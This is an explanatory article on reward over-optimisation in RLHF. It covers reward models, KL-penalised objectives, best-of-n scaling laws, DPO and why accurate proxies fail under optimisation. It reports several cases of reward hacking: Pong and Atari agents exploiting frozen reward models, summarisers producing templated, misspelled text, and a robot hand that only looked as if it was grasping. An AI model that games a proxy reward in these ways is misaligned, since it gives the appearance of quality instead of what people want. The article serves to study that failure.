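# Reward over-optimisation in RLHF: why a learned reward model stops tracking human preferences

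## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, but it needs far more judgements than people can give. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, they had 5,000 human comparisons and 2 million sampled continuations to grade. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, on the human comparisons and use it to grade the answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, which is higher for answers that the labellers would probably have preferred. Over-optimisation means training the language model against that number so far that the number keeps rising while the answers get worse.

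### The training pipeline

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions; here it means the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.
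2. **Comparisons and the reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers that the models had written. The researchers fitted the reward model to these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

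The third step uses no human labels. Developers can repeat the second step with answers from the newly trained policy, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the supervised models' answers, but was then used to score answers from the policy being trained in the third step.

### How comparisons become scores

Labellers compare answers because people struggle to grade them on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early trials, as did Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The RLHF method used for language models developed from the 2017 paper's work on video games and simulated robots.

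The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

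The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs one number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained such a model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They minimised the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the summary the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss is near zero when the chosen summary scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores lower.

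Since only differences enter the formula, comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy either. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another. Researchers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the average score of answers from the policy before RLHF.

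Using the formula also means assuming that labellers almost never make a mistake when one answer is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they added a 10% chance that the labeller responds at random.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure the move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy. Then, for a prompt x,

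KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy keeps only answers that hold half of the reference policy's probability, each of those answers becomes twice as likely, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it keeps only a thousandth of the probability, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues use its square root, the optimisation distance d.

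Most RLHF does not maximise the reward alone. It maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ, which many papers write as β, sets the price of drifting. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues had a third: their labellers judged only the style of a text, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. The drift can be very sensitive to λ. In three of the summarisation runs by Stiennon and colleagues, which shared a starting point and a reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. A penalty and a fixed budget of KL divergence are two forms of the same problem, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits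 of Language Model Alignment*, with λ determining the size of the budget.

The penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies both the product and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Summing over every possible answer is impractical, so developers use PPO to approach the solution step by step. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

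For example, suppose the reference policy produces some odd answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it two points above all the others, which tie. The optimal policy produces that answer 0.7% of the time at λ = 1 and 96% of the time at λ = 0.2. This increase is what RLHF is meant to achieve if the two points reflect real merit, but if they are an error in the reward model, the policy now gives an overrated answer almost every time.

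### Best-of-n sampling

It is possible to optimise against a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure amounts to a new policy, and Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for its KL divergence from the reference policy.

We can derive the formula by ranking the reference policy's answers by score and letting u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of the new probability to the old. Averaged over best-of-n answers, the logarithm of this ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the result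 is log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, so d is 2.4. The divergence grows slowly from there, reaching only about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

The argument relies on an unstated assumption that the samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can give the better answer every time, and that policy is only 0.69 nats from the reference, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer. For this bound to guarantee an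 error below 0.01 nats at n = 1,000, no answer can have a probability above about one in 200 million. That is plausible for long free-form answers but impossible for answers to a yes-or-no question. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to the wider family of f-divergences, which includes KL divergence.

### Proxy reward, labellers' judgements and what people want

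The policy is trained to maximise a proxy reward, a score that approximates the labellers' judgements. Those judgements in turn approximate the true reward, which is what people actually want from an answer, and either approximation can fail.

The reward model can incorrectly predict the labellers' judgements. Stiennon and colleagues expected their model to make such errors because it had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Researchers can measure this kind of failure by asking the labellers to judge the new answers.

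Asking labellers does not help when their judgements are the problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that became "smart copiers", mostly lifting whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently checked for copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The researchers warned that success with the same labellers who supplied the training data does not show that their judgements capture what matters. Agreement was also low. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Stiennon and colleagues later trained their labellers more closely. Those labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%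 of paired comparisons, slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers.

Even careful labellers express only some people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values more broadly.

Most controlled experiments on over-optimisation don't use human labellers. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used its score, the gold reward, to measure quality. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "gold reward" differently, for a score that reflects preferences perfectly.) This design lets researchers measure how far a proxy departs from the 6-billion-parameter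 model, but it cannot detect cases where that model is itself wrong about human preferences.

### Goodhart's law and the difference from overfitting

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. People now usually put his point more simply: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is an instance of this adage, known as Goodhart's law. The adage doesn't include a mechanism, but later writers have distinguished four mechanisms that produce the effect.

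Over-optimisation also resembles overfitting, and Stiennon and colleagues used that word for it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates the two. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has improved at the task it trained on, which was to get high scores from the reward model, and it can still get high scores on prompts it has never seen, but those scores no longer track the goal. Testing on held-out prompts, the standard check for overfitting, can reveal this only if something other than that reward model scores the responses.

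The distinction holds for the policy but less neatly for the reward model, which can overfit, in the ordinary sense, the comparisons it is trained on. Lambert lists this overfitting as one possible source of over-optimisation.

### The first observations

Researchers saw this failure in games before they saw it in language models. Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them only at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the game's reward. Careless labellers cannot be the explanation, because a program supplied the labels in this test directly from that reward.

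In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual game score plummeted. The researchers saw such reward hacking persist only when the reward model received no new feedback.

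Stiennon and colleagues then found the same thing in language. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. In the samples they published from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, the summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about a flatmate's rent and an employee who watched Netflix all day followed nearly the same template, including the misspellings and the closing plea for help, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

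## How does answer quality change as optimisation increases?

Stiennon and colleagues needed new human comparisons for every point on their curve of summary quality, and finding an equation for such a curve takes many more points. Gao and colleagues could collect that many because they used a gold reward model instead of human labellers. They found that as optimisation increases, gold reward rises and then falls along a curve regular enough to extrapolate.

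### Measuring the curve with a gold model

The experiment used InstructGPT's prompts and GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on the InstructGPT demonstrations and had it write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model then labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

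They then optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n, recording the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The researchers scaled the gold rewards so that a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and results for single questions are often erratic. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55.

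### Two laws and their peaks

For best-of-n, the average gold reward R at optimisation distance d follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning (RL) it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error. The RL law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

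The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a value of β times that distance, and falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

The table below shows an example with invented coefficients, where α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for RL, and β is 0.2 for both.

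| KL divergence (nats) | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | 20.1 | – | – | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples, and at 60,000 it has lost only 7% of its peak gain. Losing the rest would take more samples than anyone would draw. RL has no such limit, because further training can always move the policy further from its starting point. Its peak is also harder to predict, because d at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. Raising β from 0.20 to 0.24 moves the RL peak from 55 nats to 20, but the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 4.3.

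The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it accurately predicted gold rewards beyond the data used to choose its form. Gao and colleagues chose the form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL law also extrapolated well from low to high divergences, but that was a weaker test because they had not fixed its form in advance. They found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to d. Their fits underestimated it at large divergences.

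Under best-of-n, the true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that it changes direction at most once, which would leave four possible shapes: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising then falling, or falling then rising. But the theorem as stated is too general, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good answers are those that the proxy ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 50,000, so quality changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the average true reward, plotted against the proxy's ranking, itself changes direction at most once. That is plausible for averages over many prompts,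 but much less so for a single question like the one about the sponge.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

To isolate the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the RL fits, α was the same for every proxy and only β shrank as proxies grew. The early gains were therefore about the same for small and large proxies, but they lasted longer with large ones.

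Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found gains from using larger versions of a newer kind of reward model, which reads two answers and writes out which is better. They trained policies to write stories and calculated the policies' Elo ratings from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold model. With reward models that gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 when the reward model was the same size, and 1719 when it had 14 billion parameters. The trend was less regular with reward models that reasoned before deciding, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

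More data also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer barely beat chance, whatever their size. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between it and the proxy reward, but α and β changed less cleanly with data than with model size.

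The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The larger policy therefore does not seem to have found the reward model's errors sooner, as might be expected of a more capable policy.

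Raychev and colleagues tried four policy sizes. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when the recorded training ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130, although its peak was the highest. Larger policies therefore seem to have exploited the judge earlier, which did not happen in the first experiment. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first experiment located peaks by KL divergence and this one by training steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

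### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n has usually both gained more and over-optimised more than RL, which Gao and colleagues describe as RL consuming far more KL. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the reference policy wrote, so its divergence grows no faster than log n. PPO changes the policy in small steps that build on each other, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The true difference may be larger than Gao and colleagues' plots show, because they calculated the divergence of best-of-n from the standard formula, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound.

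Much of the KL divergence that RL adds may do nothing to improve answers, because KL divergence measures every change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose an answer contains 20 words that the reference policy is equally likely to spell in the British or the American way, and training makes the policy always choose the British spelling. That adds 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, which is more than the KL divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, and the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

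A divergence of 10 nats represents different amounts of optimisation in different methods, so a safe limit found with best-of-n does not carry over to PPO. Within one method the measure works well, and in these experiments a KL penalty did not change how much gold reward RL achieved at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, which both directly optimise. RL still starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, but later reaches a higher peak in gold reward.

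### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and its relatives also over-optimise, even though they fit no separate reward model and, in their basic form, generate no new answers during training.

These methods treat λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of an answer. Each minimises the average of a function g(z), where z is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's. In DPO, g(z) = −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the margin grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (z − 1)², which penalises margins both below and above 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

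The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of λ for each method. GPT-4 compared the new summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The researchers saw similar trends with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

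With win rate in place of gold reward, the RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the results support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of the two equations describes it. Win rates are also on a different scale from scores. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n can beat the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, even when the judge is the reward it optimises. This ceiling can explain why a win rate levels off, but not why it falls.

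Model size mattered more here than policy size did in the earlier PPO experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved far from the reference and over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the PPO results, where larger reward models delayed the peak. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so making it larger improves both. IPO's advantage also fits its loss, which stops rewarding the policy for widening a margin that is already wide enough.

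This can happen without a reward model to exploit because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons constrain only the answers they contain, which are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring A over B and one favouring B over A. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, so the policy can minimise it by splitting all the probability between them, or by giving almost all of it to C, which nobody has judged.

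They tested whether this happens in training with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After supervised training on three paths, the network received a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability onto paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the comparison. When they compared language models of the same size, they found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences and the win rate.

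The same curve appears with rubrics, where the reward comes from checking an answer against a list of written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240 on a separate set of hard health questions. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the gold score had fallen below that peak. In a matching experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

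### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, and increasing the other does not raise it.

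Their model treats RLHF as selection from a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The base policy chooses among the relevant answers independently of their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The trained policy can depend on the M comparisons in any way, provided its divergence from the base policy is at most K. The proof gives two bounds on the trained policy's gain over μ.

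**The divergence budget.** A standard inequality limits how much the average of a quantity can change between two distributions with divergence K. For normally distributed rewards, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Since √K is the optimisation distance d, this is a straight line in d, in keeping with the early part of the measured curves.

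M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gives an average reward of only μ. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among those the data cover. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), which leads to a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on the policy's expected gain over μ.

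Aouad and colleagues show that these limits are nearly attainable. They construct a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. A policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer from a random subset whose size is determined by K. When M and K are large, this policy comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

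This suggests setting the budget K close to log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the achievable gain, and a larger one cannot increase it. Each doubling of the data raises the suggested budget by only 0.69 nats. If p were 1%, for example, the budget would be about 8.0 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 10.3 for 3 million, and the achievable gain would rise by about 13%. Because p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures in practice, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget as a dataset grows than for choosing the first one.

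To test the predicted dependence on data, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on from 600 comparisons to the full set. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights a fixed set of sampled answers to approximate the solution of the KL-penalised problem.

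With noiseless labels, √log M, where M is the dataset size, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward (R² of 0.970 to 0.992). With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95 to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or to √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, plain log M fitted almost as well as √log M (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it did slightly better. The experiment therefore clearly supports logarithmic returns to data, but gives only weak evidence for √log M over log M. Because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, the results do not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

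The theorem bounds the best achievable gain. In the construction that nearly attains this bound, the proxy reward of each answer is its expected gold reward given the data. On average, the proxy is therefore accurate for whichever answer the policy chooses, and optimising it harder never makes the answers worse. The achievable gain levels off once K exceeds log(pM). Real reward models overrate some answers, and a policy that favours those answers can do worse than this plateau. The theorem does not predict how much worse, or how soon.

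### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a learned reward model, so it may misjudge the unusual answers that heavy optimisation produces. In the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model was trained on votes on human-written Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on stories held back from training. That result is weak evidence of how well it judges machine-written stories late in training. In one setting, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was at its peak.

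The researchers also used a second model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The gold model had clearly favoured the policies whose judges gave only a verdict, but the second model chose those policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

Gold and proxy models can also share errors, since they often come from the same family and the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels. An answer that both models score too highly looks like a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from transferring to real settings.

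Experiments with human judges avoid both problems and show the same rise and fall. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons, optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against them with several methods, including PPO and best-of-n, and had crowdworkers judge the results. Win rates rose with the proxy reward up to a point and then fell. The same happened when the crowdworkers were replaced by a simulated crowd of 13 differently prompted annotators, with some random errors added. The decline disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt did both the labelling and the judging, even though that prompt agreed with the human majority more often than the simulated crowd did.

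The likely reason is that human labels are less consistent. A human label differed from the majority of three other human labels 35% of the time, while a label from the GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of three others from the same prompt only 10% of the time. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which policies can exploit sooner. Noise cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent labels. Answer quality may therefore peak later in experiments with clean synthetic labels than it would with human labels.

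Gold-model studies also leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, because they define the gold model's preferences as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand, from Christiano and colleagues' research, that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, which counted as success according to the labels.

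## Why does a reward model that is accurate on test data fail when it is optimised?

Developers usually test a reward model on answers much like those in its training data, counting how often it prefers the same answer as the labeller. Optimisation then makes some rare answers common, including some that the reward model overrates, so quality can fall even when test accuracy is high.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
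|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, the worst answer, above both. A test on random answers from the reference policy seldom includes C, because the policy produces A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time. The chance of drawing A then B is 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401, while the chances of drawing A then C and B then C are each 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. Among pairs of different answers, the proxy is therefore right 0.2401 / (0.2401 + 0.0098 + 0.0098) = 92% of the time.

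The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem multiplies each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/λ) and rescales the products to add up to one. At λ = 0.4, the products are:

- A: 0.49 × e^1.5 = 2.196
- B: 0.49 × e^1.0 = 1.332
- C: 0.02 × e^2.5 = 0.244

The products total 3.772, so the new probabilities are 0.582, 0.353 and 0.065. The average true reward is 0.582 × 0.9 + 0.353 × 0.6 + 0.065 × 0.4 = 0.762, up from 0.743 under the reference policy. At λ = 0.1 the exponents are four times as large, so the products become 197.7, 26.8 and 440.5, and C becomes the most common answer.

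| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.065 | 0.56 | 0.762 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.63 | 0.744 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.86 | 0.557 |

True reward peaks near λ = 0.36, and almost all of the gain is gone by λ = 0.2. As λ approaches zero, the policy gives C every time and true reward falls to 0.4.

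Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the reward model overrates an answer. If C had a proxy reward of 0.61 instead of 1.0, the proxy would still rank 92% of pairs correctly. But at λ = 0.1, C would have a probability of only 0.04, and true reward would rise to 0.85 instead of falling to 0.56.

### How optimisation magnifies reward errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the change in true reward. Let w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), which is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of answer y. Then

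change in average true reward = Cov_ref(true reward, w),

where Cov_ref is the covariance over answers drawn from the reference policy. The proof takes one line. The new average is the reference policy's average of true reward times w, and w itself averages 1, so subtracting the old average leaves a covariance. The identity holds whatever the distribution of rewards, provided the averages are finite. It describes the exact solution of the penalised problem, though, and in their experiments PPO fell well short of that solution.

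In the example at λ = 0.1, w is 0.61 for A, 0.08 for B and 33 for C. C makes up only 2% of the reference policy's answers, and test accuracy gives it no extra weight. But its w is large enough to make the covariance −0.186, which is the fall from 0.743 to 0.557.

As 1/λ increases, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy, so any peak lies where this covariance is zero. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar condition for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. For this method, any peak in true reward lies where the covariance between true reward and the proxy's ranking is zero. In the three-answer example, the covariance between proxy and true reward is 0.011 under the reference policy, zero near λ = 0.36 and −0.042 at λ = 0.1. A positive correlation on test data therefore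 guarantees only that the first small step of optimisation increases true reward.

To isolate the damage from reward errors, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy with one optimised for the true reward at the same λ. Define an answer's error as its proxy reward minus its true reward. Since

exp(proxy/λ) = exp(true/λ) × exp(error/λ),

the proxy-trained policy is the ideal policy with each probability multiplied by exp(error/λ) and then rescaled. The errors in the example are −0.3 for A, −0.2 for B and +0.6 for C. At λ = 0.1, the ideal policy would give C only 0.03% of the time and earn a true reward of 0.886. The errors favour C over A by 0.9, which multiplies the odds of C against A by e^9, or about 8,100. At λ = 0.4 the same errors multiply those odds by only 9.5. The loss relative to the ideal policy grows from 0.04 at λ = 0.4 to 0.33 at λ = 0.1.

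The multipliers grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the same of this loss, but that is not true in general, because the loss cannot exceed the range of the true rewards (0.5 in the example). Errors are harmful when they favour worse answers, so even a large error can be harmless. An error that is the same for all answers to a prompt cancels out in the rescaling. A proxy equal to twice the true reward also has large errors, but using it has the same effect as halving λ, so it never lowers true reward.

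They also argue that the Bradley–Terry loss does not keep these errors small, because comparisons record which answer won but not by how much. For instance, if one answer wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and nothing in the data limits that gap.

### Goodhart's law applied to reward models

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used these mechanisms to interpret their scaling laws.

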